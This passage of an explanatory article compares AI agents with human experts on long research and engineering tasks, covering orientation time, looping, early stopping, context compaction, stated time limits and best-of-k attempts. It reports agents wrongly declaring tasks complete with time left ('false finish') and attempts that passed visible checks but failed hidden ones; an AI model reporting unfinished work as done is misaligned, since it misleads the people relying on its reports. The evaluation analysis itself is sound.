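| Hour | Agent | Person | Person without the first two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
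| 4 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.39 | 0.57 | unknown |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.60 | unknown |

Leaving out the person's two hours of orientation moves the crossover from four hours to about an hour and a half. The shift is more than two hours because the agent's score is also lower earlier in the day. Under a two-hour limit, the person now wins instead of the agent. The person's final lead barely changes, from 0.20 after eight hours with orientation to 0.22 after six hours without it. How an already oriented person would use another two hours is unknown, since the run contains only six hours of work after the reading.

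The result also depends on what the person was doing at the start. If they spent one of the flat hours on orientation and the other on a failed idea, only the orientation hour should be excluded, and the crossover falls at about two hours and 50 minutes.

The main argument for excluding orientation time is that employees keep using what they learn during it on later tasks. Even if all 70 hours spent on that first NanoGPT record were learning, they come to less than four hours for each of the contributor's 18 records. Counting all the learning time against a single task makes people appear to need far more time per task than they do on a team that already employs them.

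There are also reasons to count the time people spend reading before they start. Their later gains depend on it, so a curve that leaves it out shows the benefit of the preparation but not the time it took. Experienced contributors also have to read when a problem is new, and one NanoGPT contributor spent much of a 40-hour record on research papers. The agent also starts without knowing the code, so it would be hard to call the time equal if only the person got a head start.

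Subtracting hours afterwards involves too much guesswork to support a headline result, at least when nobody recorded how people spent them. A better approach would be to let people study the code for a day before timing starts, and to give the agent the same material and a chance to make notes on it. Researchers would then be comparing participants who both know the code over the eight hours, and could report the cost of the study day separately.

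## Why agents start fast and then stall or loop

An agent can skip much of the orientation that takes up a person's first hours. Its model was trained on an enormous amount of code and technical writing, so the agent usually starts with knowledge of the standard methods. The agents in RE-Bench could search the internet but looked up practically nothing. Parikh told The Cognitive Revolution that METR may also have tried supplying relevant papers, without much effect.

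Agents also read and write very quickly. A bad first script wastes only a few minutes, so it makes sense to run something and see what happens. But the agent then commits to an approach before finding out whether it suits the problem, and the agents of 2024 often kept returning to that first approach. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had a similar experience in everyday work. Labenz and a model kept trying and failing to fix a strange error until a friend took a quick look and suggested a fresh virtual machine, which solved the problem.

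### Four reasons for a flat curve

A flat progress curve can have at least four causes, each needing a different remedy. Evaluators can usually tell them apart by reading the transcript (the record of everything the agent wrote and every result it got back) and then changing one thing about the run.

| Cause | What the transcript contains | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | The same command or the same kind of fix, over and over, with the same failure | Restart the agent with an empty record |
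| Stopping early | A final answer, or a statement that the task is finished or impossible, with time left | Tell the agent to continue |
| Running out of memory | Files read again, failed experiments repeated and earlier decisions lost, often just after a summary | Give the model a larger memory |
| No better idea | Varied, sensible attempts that bring tiny gains or none | Hand the same files to a stronger model |

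A restart breaks a loop but also clears an overfull memory, so an agent that improves afterwards could have had either problem. If a larger memory alone gets the agent making progress again, memory was probably the cause. A stronger model may loop less and remember more, as well as have better ideas, so it makes sense to leave that test until last.

Hume's session with Claude Opus 4.5 shows how a plateau can mislead. The plateau came mostly from the model stopping too early, though the supposed hard limit looked like a lack of ideas. However, the cycle count that Hume gave the model was also a hint that a better solution existed.

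### Counting loops

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a loop. *DeLoop* (2026) counts any step that repeats an earlier tool call exactly and gets the same result. In its example, a small model has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It runs the same search three times without marking the server it found, so it gets the same coordinates each time.

By that definition, the second and third searches are looping actions. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) allows the same action twice in the same state, so it would count only the third search. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) looks for a sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice, so three searches in a row wouldn't count. *TIDE* (2026) measures the share of all actions that repeat a cycle the agent has just completed. A "loop rate" is therefore hard to interpret without its definition.

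Exact matching also misses many stuck agents. An agent that slightly changes one setting before each failed run never repeats a command, but it may be just as stuck. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) handles this by giving a second model a summary of the last 24 actions, including commands and types of error. The second model should call the agent stuck only when the same kind of edit, test or failure keeps coming back without progress, and should not intervene if the failures are changing or the agent is narrowing down the problem.

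*Probing an Embodied LLM* offers a plausible explanation of why loops persist. Its agents had to open a mechanical puzzle by moving joints. When a joint didn't move, the puzzle looked the same, so the model got no new information that might prompt a different choice. Success rates fell as loops became more common (correlation of −0.69). The agents eventually broke out of their loops, but often too late to solve the puzzle within the action limit.

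*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on long software tasks. It tested 13 combinations of model and harness on 20 projects, such as rebuilding a large program in another language, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. Each combination attempted each project five times, for 1,300 runs. In one run, the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

Runs with long stretches of identical calls rarely succeeded. In Anthropic's Claude Code harness, the pass rate fell from 41.9% in the runs with the least repetition to 3.2% in those with the most. Pass rates also fell steadily in two of the other four main harnesses, but not in the remaining two. These figures can't show that repetition causes failure, because a hard project makes an agent more likely both to repeat itself and to fail. *Stop Going in Circles* found repetition in successful runs too, and treats it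 as a sign that an agent may need help.

Desai and colleagues also ranked the runs within each project by how many tokens they used, which removes most of the effect of difficulty. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. Longer runs did slightly worse even on the same projects, but the gap is much smaller.

The harness made a big difference to how often agents repeated tool calls. In Terminus 2, an open-source harness, 32% of tool calls duplicated an earlier call in the same run, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Some of this difference may come from the models, since Terminus 2 ran seven and Claude Code only two. These figures also overstate the waste, because rerunning the same tests after changing the code counts as a duplicate. Under a stricter count, which includes rereading the same file and making edits that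 change nothing, 6% to 18% of tool calls were wasted in every harness.

### Stopping with time left

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on early stopping. It tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit. Subtasks earn partial credit, so the score shows how far an agent got. In 79% of the runs that failed to solve the task, the agent was still working at the deadline. In 19% it had stopped on its own, and the rest had technical faults.

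The runs that hit the deadline were far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 out of 1, depending on the model. Some of these agents may have been looping and others just slow, and we can't tell which from the missed deadline alone. An agent whose score is still rising at the deadline hasn't reached a plateau.

In some of the 124 runs that ended early, the agent gave up with most of the work undone. Kimi K2.6 averaged a score of 0.11 in the runs it ended early. In 14 other runs, the agent had scored at least 0.75 and wrongly treated the task as complete, which Li and colleagues call a false finish. Seven models did this on the same legal task, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left.

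When seven models stop at nearly the same point, the task is probably part of the reason. The final tests were hidden, and the agents may have fixed everything they could see was wrong. Telling them to continue might not have helped unless they also knew how to look for the remaining faults.

Early stopping was less common in *SWE-Marathon*. Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failures, and it attributed 7.6% to stopping too soon and 31.4% to running out of time. The largest group, 41.6%, was code that didn't work. Those agents mainly lacked a good way to check their own work, and they hadn't plateaued.

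### When the memory fills up

A model's context window limits how much text it can read at once. In *SWE-Marathon*, the windows ranged from about 200,000 to a million tokens, while the median run used 7.6 million. The harness resends most of the record to the model at every step, and each resend adds to the total, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The models wrote only about 0.5% of all tokens themselves.

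Long runs can still outgrow the context window. The harness then replaces the older part of the record with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary might keep the current plan but omit that the agent already tried a certain fix and that it failed. The agent may then try the fix again, which looks like looping, although the model no longer has a record of the first attempt.

*SWE-Marathon* reports that none of the 71 Terminus 2 runs that used a summary passed, compared with 8.9% of the runs that didn't use one. At a pass rate of 8.9%, about six of the 71 would have passed, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the harness only summarises when a run has gone on for a long time, and many of those runs were probably already in trouble. A proper test would repeat the same runs with a larger context window.

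Parikh concluded that the agents of 2024 were held back less by the context window than by trouble planning and carrying out a long series of steps. When a message grew too long in RE-Bench, METR's harness shortened it and saved the full version in a file, but Parikh couldn't recall an agent ever opening one of these files.

### The apple-picking model

The remaining possibility is that the agent works properly and has run out of improvements it can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turn this into a small mathematical model. Improvements to a program are apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, while an agent picks faster but can reach only a share λ, the ones on the lower branches. If *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which they find apples, then

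share of apples remaining = λe^(−*r*_H*x*_H − *r*_A*x*_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−*r*_H*x*_H).

The first term represents the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only people can pick. In each period, each worker picks a constant proportion of the apples still within reach, so everyone slows down, but only the agent's total levels off at the number of low apples.

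Suppose there are 100 apples and the agent can reach 60 of them. To keep things simple, assume that a day costs the same for both, with *r*_A = 1 and *r*_H = 0.2 per day. Working alone on a full tree, they pick the following totals:

| Days of work | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 18 |
| 2 | 52 | 33 |
| 4.5 | 59 | 59 |
| 9 | 60 | 83 |

After four and a half days, the agent and the person have picked the same number of apples. Two agents working that long, nine days in total, pick 60 apples, while two people pick 83. The second agent adds less than one apple to the first agent's total. A person taking over from the first agent could add as much in about 40 minutes of an eight-hour day.

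The amount of human work that an agent can replace also depends on who has already worked on the program. If a person picks for a week first, the agent's four and a half days are still worth four and a half of the person's, because the person has left high and low apples in their original proportions. If another agent has picked first, the agent's days are worth almost nothing.

In this example, the best plan is to stop the agent before it finishes, after about 1.8 days, when it has picked 50 apples, and bring in the person. Ten low apples remain, but from then on the person picks faster than the agent would.

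Cunningham and Shetty support the model with examples of agents making real but shallow improvements. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small training program for about two days. It tried around 700 changes, and about 20 helped. These were mostly adjustments to settings, and together they made training about 11% faster. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two AI-assisted contributions saved about 1% each, while Muon, a new training method that people devised, saved 21%.

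The model is a useful way to think about plateaus, but the evidence for it is loose. Cunningham and Shetty value an agent's contribution at about one week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. All their examples date from April 2026 or earlier, and AI models have improved a lot since then.

The model has several acknowledged simplifications. The tree is fixed, but in practice a person's discovery often creates new easy improvements for agents. Workers search at random, while real researchers choose where to look. The model also leaves out the cost of experiments, which can slow both people and agents.

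The model also treats two agents working side by side as equivalent to one agent working twice as long, but *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that longer runs and additional parallel runs improve results in different ways. The ceiling can also be hard to find. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* reports that METR's researchers expected the RE-Bench curves to flatten quickly as they added more attempts by 2024 agents, and were surprised when the results kept improving.

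The most serious difficulty is that looping or poor memory would produce the same curve as running out of reachable apples. Cunningham and Shetty write that agents that have stalled need either stronger models or better harnesses. If a better harness is enough, the model could already reach the remaining apples.

### Longer runs since November 2025

Until late 2025, giving an agent a bigger budget rarely changed the result much. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that many models levelled off quickly because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks. AISI and the security company Irregular then gave older and newer models unusually large budgets on their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used some form of compaction.

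The older models improved somewhat with larger token budgets, but those released since November 2025 gained more and made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that the agents couldn't do them.

AISI notes that the samples were small and covered only cybersecurity. It also couldn't fully separate the model's effect from the harness's, although models in similar harnesses differed in how much they gained. A later AISI paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested seven models on simulated attacks, including one with 32 steps, and again found no plateau.

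In AISI's tests, "no plateau" means that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If an agent gains five points between the first hour and the second, it needs until the fourth hour to gain five more and until the eighth to gain another five. Plotted against hours, its progress seems to stall even though it is still improving.

The gains also depend on the kind of work. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* describes a broader AISI study of seven benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. AISI found that extra computing helped most where agents could check their own work, for example by running code, and helped little where feedback was missing or late.

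*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reaches a more cautious conclusion. It finds a plateau in every release period it examines, although the largest budget that models can use productively has grown over time. This is compatible with AISI's results if the newest models also level off, but at budgets larger than those AISI tried.

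### MirrorCode: fourteen hours, nineteen days

The longest runs come from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR. An agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and check its own version against example tests. A task counts as solved only if the new program produces exactly the right output on every test, including hidden ones.

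Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which technically counts as a failure. Another run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

Long runs don't always succeed. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate at the launch in June 2026, at 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. But one agent worked for 14 hours and finished one test short of a perfect result, which it couldn't have done if it had got stuck after the first hour. That run also shows that compaction needn't ruin a run, since Epoch AI uses it whenever the record outgrows the context window.

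MirrorCode suits agents unusually well because they always have a correct answer to compare with, and each failed test points to something specific to fix. A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) objects that most of the programs are collections of small standard functions, so an agent can build them piece by piece. The models have probably also seen the original code in training. Epoch AI can't rule out that memorisation had some effect, but considers it unlikely to explain most of the results, because agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had memorised.

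### Do frontier agents still loop?

Agents still loop sometimes, but looping no longer describes how the strongest ones usually work. Recent models clearly gain from a budget 50 times larger, which an agent stuck repeating itself would not. In a good harness, repetition now seems to slow agents without stopping them, wasting perhaps a tenth of their tool calls. Severe loops, such as the 877 identical calls, still occur in long runs and seem to depend heavily on the harness.

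The slowdown has held up better than the rest of the old finding, and METR still assumed it for most tasks in its July 2026 note. It now tends to come later, and on work that an agent can test for itself, it may come after the eight hours are over.

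## How a stated time limit changes the work

The point at which progress slows can also depend on how much time the participant expects to have. The two-hour point on an eight-hour progress curve is an early reading, taken while the participant still expected six more hours. In a true two-hour run, the participant knows from the start that there are only two hours. Researchers often use early readings in place of true short runs because one long run supplies every point on the curve.

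For anyone who plans, progress two hours into an eight-hour task can differ a lot from progress under a two-hour limit. Suppose an engineer needs 20 minutes to test each change to a program, and could spend two hours building a tool that cuts this to five minutes. With eight hours, the tool is worth building because it allows 72 tests instead of 24. With two hours, building it would leave no time for tests, so the engineer runs six slow ones instead. A measurement two hours into the eight-hour run would show no progress, though the same engineer with a two-hour limit would probably have made some.

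A good planner should do at least as well in a true short run as in an early reading from a longer run, because they can always copy the first two hours of their long plan. Early readings should therefore underestimate what careful planners can do in a short time, but be about right for participants who work the same way whatever the limit.

### Who lost out in RE-Bench

METR took people's two-hour scores in RE-Bench from the first two hours of their eight-hour runs, but agents also had separate runs of 30 minutes and two hours. The two-hour comparison was therefore between people who were pacing themselves for eight hours and agents whose whole run lasted two hours, a difference that would favor the agents if it favored either side.

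No RE-Bench expert worked to a two-hour limit, so nobody knows how much one would have changed their scores at two hours. They would still have had to read the code, but like the applicants in Anthropic's two-hour hiring test, they would probably have left time for some of the easy improvements, which would have reduced the agents' early lead. The human scores at eight hours don't have this problem, because the experts did have eight hours.

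PaperBench compared people and o1 more evenly, because it took the early scores of both from long runs. The comparison is still fair only if o1 paced itself as people do, and agents vary a great deal in how they pace themselves.

### Six models, from four minutes to eight hours

The best evidence on how agents respond to a time limit comes from *OWE-Bench*, which the company Mercor published in November 2026. Its 26 tasks include designing an electric aircraft, forecasting storm surges, speeding up a database and teaching a language model chess tactics. The limits range from 4 to 18 hours, and the median is 8. Agents can test their work on the cases they receive, but hidden cases determine the score. A score of 0 matches the starting solution, and 100 is an estimated ceiling.

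Mercor ran six models on every task at the full time limit and at seven shorter ones, down to 1/128 of the full time. Each limit had its own runs, with the limit stated in the instructions, so the short runs are not longer runs cut off early. The table gives average scores at six of the eight limits, and its headings convert each fraction to the time allowed for an eight-hour task.

| Model | 4 min | 15 min | 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | Share of limit used |
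|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 82–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 95–106% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 60–75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 | 95–106% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 56–94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 74–103% |

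(Some shares exceed 100% because the harness checks the clock only between steps.)

The two GPT models work until the limit, and each doubling of the time adds about 5 points to their scores. The two Claude models stop on their own after using a fairly steady share of the time allowed. Doubling the limit adds only about 2 points to their scores when the limit is short, but about 10 when it is long. The ranking therefore changes with the limit. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, but Fable ties it at a quarter and leads by 10 points at the full time.

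Even for Fable, each extra hour adds less than the one before. On the table's eight-hour scale, going from one hour to two adds 12 points, while going from four hours to eight adds 11.

Part of the difference between the GPT and Claude models is in how they handle slow commands. The GPT models more often run them in the background and keep working. At the shorter time limits, the typical GPT run spent at least 93% of its time generating text, compared with 32% to 73% for the Claude models.

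*OWE-Bench* has no human baseline, so its curves can't show when a person would overtake any of these models. They do show that the strongest agent depends on the time limit, with Astra ahead at one hour and Fable ahead at eight. A study that compared people only with Astra would therefore leave out the agent that gains most from a longer time limit.

### Changing only the number

A longer limit gives an agent more time and also leads it to expect more time. Mercor could separate the two effects with Claude Opus 5.5 because the model kept finishing before its deadline. The researchers gave the model the same tasks and tools but told it to expect either four or eight hours.

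Opus scored higher with the eight-hour limit than with the shorter one, by 14.3 points on aircraft design (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7) and 7.1 points on storm-surge forecasting (3.6 to 10.5). Yet 38 of the 48 aircraft runs given eight hours and 40 of the 48 storm-surge runs finished within four, so most would have fit within the shorter limit.

Ten aircraft runs went past four hours, so extra time may account for some of the gain, but probably not all of it. To raise the average by 14.3 points on their own, those ten runs would have had to beat the four-hour average by about 69 points.

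In the aircraft runs, Opus paced its work according to the stated time limit, and a slower pace left more time to learn from each test flight. Each agent had twelve flights in a private simulator, and Opus always used all twelve. With four hours, it typically made the last flight after 51 minutes and stopped soon afterwards, with almost three hours unused. With eight hours, it made the last flight after 79 minutes. When Mercor raised the limit to sixteen hours, Opus spread the flights about four times as far apart, worked for 8.9 hours on average instead of 2.5, and gained another 10.8 points.

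GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours on the aircraft and got nearly the same score whether its time limit was eight hours or sixteen.

The aircraft result also contradicts the idea that a run with a short time limit should score at least as well as a longer run measured at the same point. If Mercor had told Opus it had eight hours and stopped it after four, most runs would already have finished, and the average score would probably have been higher than with a stated four-hour limit. Opus had enough time in the four-hour runs but planned it badly. People may also plan badly when a short deadline makes them rush, so the direction of the bias in RE-Bench is likely but not certain.

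### Does an early reading mislead in practice?

A stated time limit makes no visible difference on some tasks. Mercor compared snapshots taken halfway through long runs with the final results of runs given only half the time. The two tasks were designing concrete buildings and rearranging the parts of a program so that it starts with less memory traffic. On a scale of 0 to 1, the short runs scored 0.01 lower, with an interval from 0.04 lower to 0.02 higher, so the snapshots would have served nearly as well as separate short runs. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and it covers only 2 of the 26 tasks in *OWE-Bench*.

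Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found that their agent's scores at the same point in a run varied considerably with the total time allowed. The agent, Malena, is a single long session with very few added tools. They ran it with several time limits on 29 machine learning competitions, using the model DeepSeek V4 Pro (Preview). The instructions were nearly identical apart from the limit and the reminders of how much time was left. The researchers suggest that the agent changes its balance between trying new ideas and refining old ones.

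This is weaker evidence than the aircraft experiment because Brilliantov and colleagues tested one model, scored whichever of its submissions turned out best, and show the differences in a chart without stating their size. But the result covers many more tasks than Mercor's half-time comparison, and it concerns the kind of work that RE-Bench was built to measure.

The results may be mixed because some tasks require more planning than others. An aircraft designer has only twelve flights to spread over the available hours, so the number of hours matters. On the building and program tasks, the agent can check its work any number of times, and the best next step may be much the same with two hours left as with six.

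### When a short limit removes a stage of the work

A tight limit can also leave too little time for a step that the result depends on. In *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a new practice task for training another model, the target. The task has to exercise the target's known weaknesses and be neither too easy nor too hard, which means the target must solve it in one to four of six attempts. The agent can only check the difficulty of a draft by running the target on it, and must then adjust the draft if the difficulty is wrong.

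At the default limit of 45 minutes, no agent scored above 0.20 out of 1. Most of what they wrote was too easy or too hard. They spent much of the session reading records of the target's earlier attempts and left the difficulty check to the last few minutes. With 180 minutes, the strongest agent, Kimi K3, raised its score from 0.184 to 0.541.

The longer runs also used a higher reasoning setting, so Luo and colleagues claim only that the score rose, not that the extra time alone nearly tripled it. Output per hour barely rose, with Kimi K3 needing 244 minutes of work for each usable task under the short limit and 230 under the long one. Someone who wanted as many practice tasks as possible by the end of the day could have used either limit, despite the difference in scores.

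Scoring the agent 45 minutes into a 180-minute run would be close to meaningless, because it may not have written a complete task yet and would then score zero.

### What to tell both sides, and what to report

Before they start, both the people and the agent should know the time limit, whether their last version or their best one will count, and whether they gain anything by finishing early. If the people know they have eight hours but the agent's instructions don't mention a limit, only the people can plan around it, even though both have the same amount of time.

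People and agents also both need a clock. A person can look at one, but an agent has to get the time from its harness. Brilliantov and colleagues tested the effect of access to a clock in 24-hour sessions with another model, GLM 5.2. With a tool for looking up the remaining time and the computer's load, the agent's results would have earned a medal in 62.1% of the competitions, compared with 50.6% without it. Neither version had the tools for running background jobs. Some of the drop could come from losing the information about the computer's load. Adding automatic messages about the time at 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of the session to Malena's standard set-up lowered its medal rate from 59.4% to 48.9%, so it seems better to let an agent check the time than to interrupt it.

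A report should list the stated limit, the time the participant used, and the share of runs that the deadline cut off beside each score. At the shortest limit in *OWE-Bench*, the deadline stopped 90% of GPT-6 Astra's runs but only 1% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Astra's low score there comes from runs that were mostly interrupted partway through the work, while Opus nearly always ended its runs itself, treating the work as finished.

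Each point on a progress curve also needs to be labelled as either an early reading from a longer run or the final result of a shorter one. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) make this distinction clear in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They compared agents that remembered earlier research tasks with agents that started afresh, using separate runs for limits of 15, 30 and 60 minutes. They also plotted early readings from the 30-minute runs, in which the agents with memory led by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through and 1.2 points at the end. The 24-point lead doesn't show how far ahead they would be in runs limited to seven and a half minutes.

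For people, true short runs require many more hours of work, because nobody can be new to the same task twice and each time limit therefore needs a new group. Ten experts working eight hours each take 80 hours in total, and their work can also be scored at earlier points in the day. Separate groups of ten at two, four and eight hours take 140 hours. A compromise is to add only one group, at the limit where the claim matters most. In RE-Bench, that would have been two hours, and ten more experts would have added 20 hours of work.

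## Splitting the budget into several attempts

An agent can use its eight hours for one run, or split them into four runs of two hours or sixteen of half an hour. Each run starts from a clean copy of the task, and only the highest score counts. Researchers call this best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts. Every attempt counts against the fixed budget, including the discarded ones, because, as METR's Neev Parikh explained on The Cognitive Revolution, nobody could know which run was best without doing all of them.

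### The expected best of k

To find out how well best-of-k does on average, researchers record a number of runs, say *n*. They take every possible group of *k* scores from the *n*, note the best score in each group, and average those. If the scores in ascending order are *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, a formula gives the same answer directly:

expected best of *k* = Σ *x*ᵢ · C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*), summed over *i* from *k* to *n*.

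C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The *i*-th lowest score is the best in a group of *k* only if the other *k* − 1 members all come from the *i* − 1 scores below it. There are C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) such groups.

Suppose six people score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 after a day's work. Their mean is 0.63. They form 15 possible pairs. The 0.4 is the better score in one pair, 0.5 in two, 0.7 in three, 0.9 in four and 1.1 in five, so the expected best of two is

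(0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.9 × 4 + 1.1 × 5) / 15 = 0.84.

The expected best of five is 1.07, but five of the six possible groups contain the person who scored 1.1. When *k* is close to *n*, one exceptional participant therefore almost entirely determines the estimate. With six people, the formula can't estimate the best of eight.

Suppose an agent scores 0.8 in a tenth of its half-hour runs and 0.2 in the rest, for an average of 0.26. The chance that all sixteen runs miss the high score is 0.9¹⁶, or about 18.5%, so the best of sixteen averages 0.185 × 0.2 + 0.815 × 0.8 ≈ 0.69. An agent that scored 0.26 every time would have the same average but gain nothing from fifteen more runs.

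The gain from keeping the best of several attempts comes entirely from variation between them. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. That multiple is 0.56 for two attempts, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Making ten times as many attempts, a hundred instead of ten, therefore adds less than one standard deviation.

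Real scores follow a normal distribution only loosely. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) reports about 100 runs of a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on each of 12 tasks. On nine of the tasks, the normal distribution predicted that the best of 100 runs would score higher than any agent had. Scores on some tasks bunched up just below a ceiling, and scores on others had a long tail of failed runs that inflated the standard deviation.

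### How RE-Bench spent the hours

In RE-Bench, the best length for a run depended on the agent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with half-hour runs and o1-preview with two-hour runs. The two models did best in different harnesses, so the difference may not come from the models alone. Parikh said that for all the models METR tested, sixteen fresh starts did far better than one eight-hour run. An agent's eight-hour score could therefore be the best of sixteen short runs, none of which built on the others.

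METR couldn't split one person's time into several independent attempts, because a person who starts again remembers the previous attempt. Each fresh start needs a new person, so the human curve beyond eight hours combines results from different experts. Short attempts would also have been useless for people, because the best of four newcomers with two hours each would probably have scored close to zero.

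Parikh also cautioned against comparing agents at 64 hours with people at eight hours. On tasks that use GPUs, the agents get eight times as much GPU time in total, even though no single run gets more than a person did.

### Is this fair to people?

Restarting was a sensible way to use the agents of 2024, which often got stuck in loops. In everyday coding, when several steps have led nowhere, Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, goes back to the starting point and prompts the model again, sometimes with a warning about the previous error. Letting a 2024 agent run all day would have wasted most of the budget, so a comparison that allowed only one long run would have underrated what an employer could get from it.

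Splitting the budget causes problems mainly on the human side of the comparison. Four people who work for eight hours each must all learn the code, while one person who works for 32 hours learns it only once. If learning the code takes two hours, the four people spend a quarter of their time on it.

In the six-person example, one person's eight-hour day averages 0.63, and the best of four averages 1.02. To match the best of four, one person would need to gain another 0.39 in the next 24 hours. That seems possible for someone who gained 0.63 in the first eight, although later improvements are harder to find.

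Results vary between runs of one agent mostly because of luck, but between people because of skill. Taking the best result from four people is therefore closer to hiring a better engineer than to giving the same engineer more time.

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gives a yardstick for whether continued work beats fresh starts. Suppose one side makes *n* independent attempts and the other makes *m*, all equally likely to do well. The highest score is equally likely to come from any attempt, so the first side wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). The best of four attempts therefore beats a single attempt 80% of the time, whatever the task or scoring scale, as long as there are no ties. So 32 hours of continuous work is better than four separate eight-hour attempts if its result beats that of a single eight-hour attempt more than 80% of the time.

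Liu and colleagues measured four agent systems on 14 open-ended problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Early in a session, several agents improved faster than restarts would have, but by the end all four improved more slowly. On problems from programming contests, the strongest human contestants kept improving for days, faster than restarts would have. In one contest, the top ten people overtook both agents in the comparison.

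This is the best evidence that one expert working for 32 hours could beat four working for eight. It probably overstates how well people do, though, because these were the strongest contestants. If the researchers picked them by final rank, they chose people already known to have finished well.

### What repeated attempts require

Best-of-k needs a score that someone can check before choosing among the attempts. RE-Bench let participants see their scores while they worked. Parikh pointed out that an agent without such a score could write its own tests or estimate its progress, but said it is unclear how many tasks would allow this.

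The attempts must also be independent, meaning each starts from the same state and leaves nothing behind. METR could reset RE-Bench's environments because they are self-contained, but an agent that changes a company's live database may have only one attempt. Even independent attempts can be too similar to help, because every copy of a model has the same gaps in its knowledge. In the tests by Wang, Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored high but varied little from run to run, so extra runs added little.

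Running the attempts in parallel also requires more machines. Sixteen half-hour runs use eight hours of the budget whether they run one after another or in parallel, but in parallel they finish in half an hour. A task that needs six GPUs would need 96 to run all sixteen attempts at once. If the attempts shared the original six, they would slow each other down.

Parallel copies can also make an unequal comparison look equal. If sixteen copies of an agent each work for eight hours, their best result is ready at the same time as the result of one person working for eight hours, but the copies have used 128 hours of working time.

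### Choosing by the agent's own tests

The final grader often isn't available when someone has to choose an attempt. *OWE-Bench*, which grades agents on hidden cases, measured how much this matters. Its researchers had 14 models make eight attempts at each task. On the 21 tasks where they could also score the work on the cases the agents had been given, they compared three ways of choosing one attempt from the eight:

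| Choice among eight attempts | Average score on the hidden cases |
|---|---|
| At random | 25.8 |
| Highest score on the cases the agent could see | 32.2 |
| Highest score from the final grader | 38.0 |

Choosing the attempt that scored best on the visible cases captured about half of the possible gain. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6 on the full benchmark, and taking the best of eight attempts, as scored by the final grader, raised that to 68.3. A user without access to the hidden cases should expect a score well below 68.3.

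Choosing attempts by their score on the visible cases captured 71% of the gain in both machine learning and physical engineering, but only 34% in software. About one software attempt in seven passed every visible check and then scored zero on the hidden cases. In a task on detecting faults in machine bearings, every attempt got a perfect score on the visible data, so choosing by that score was no better than choosing at random. In a GPU kernel task, choosing by the visible score found the best attempt every time.

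Choosing an attempt by its final score was reasonable in RE-Bench, where participants could see the score. PaperBench participants couldn't see theirs, so by picking the best human attempt, the researchers gave people some help they wouldn't have had working alone.

### One full run against two halves

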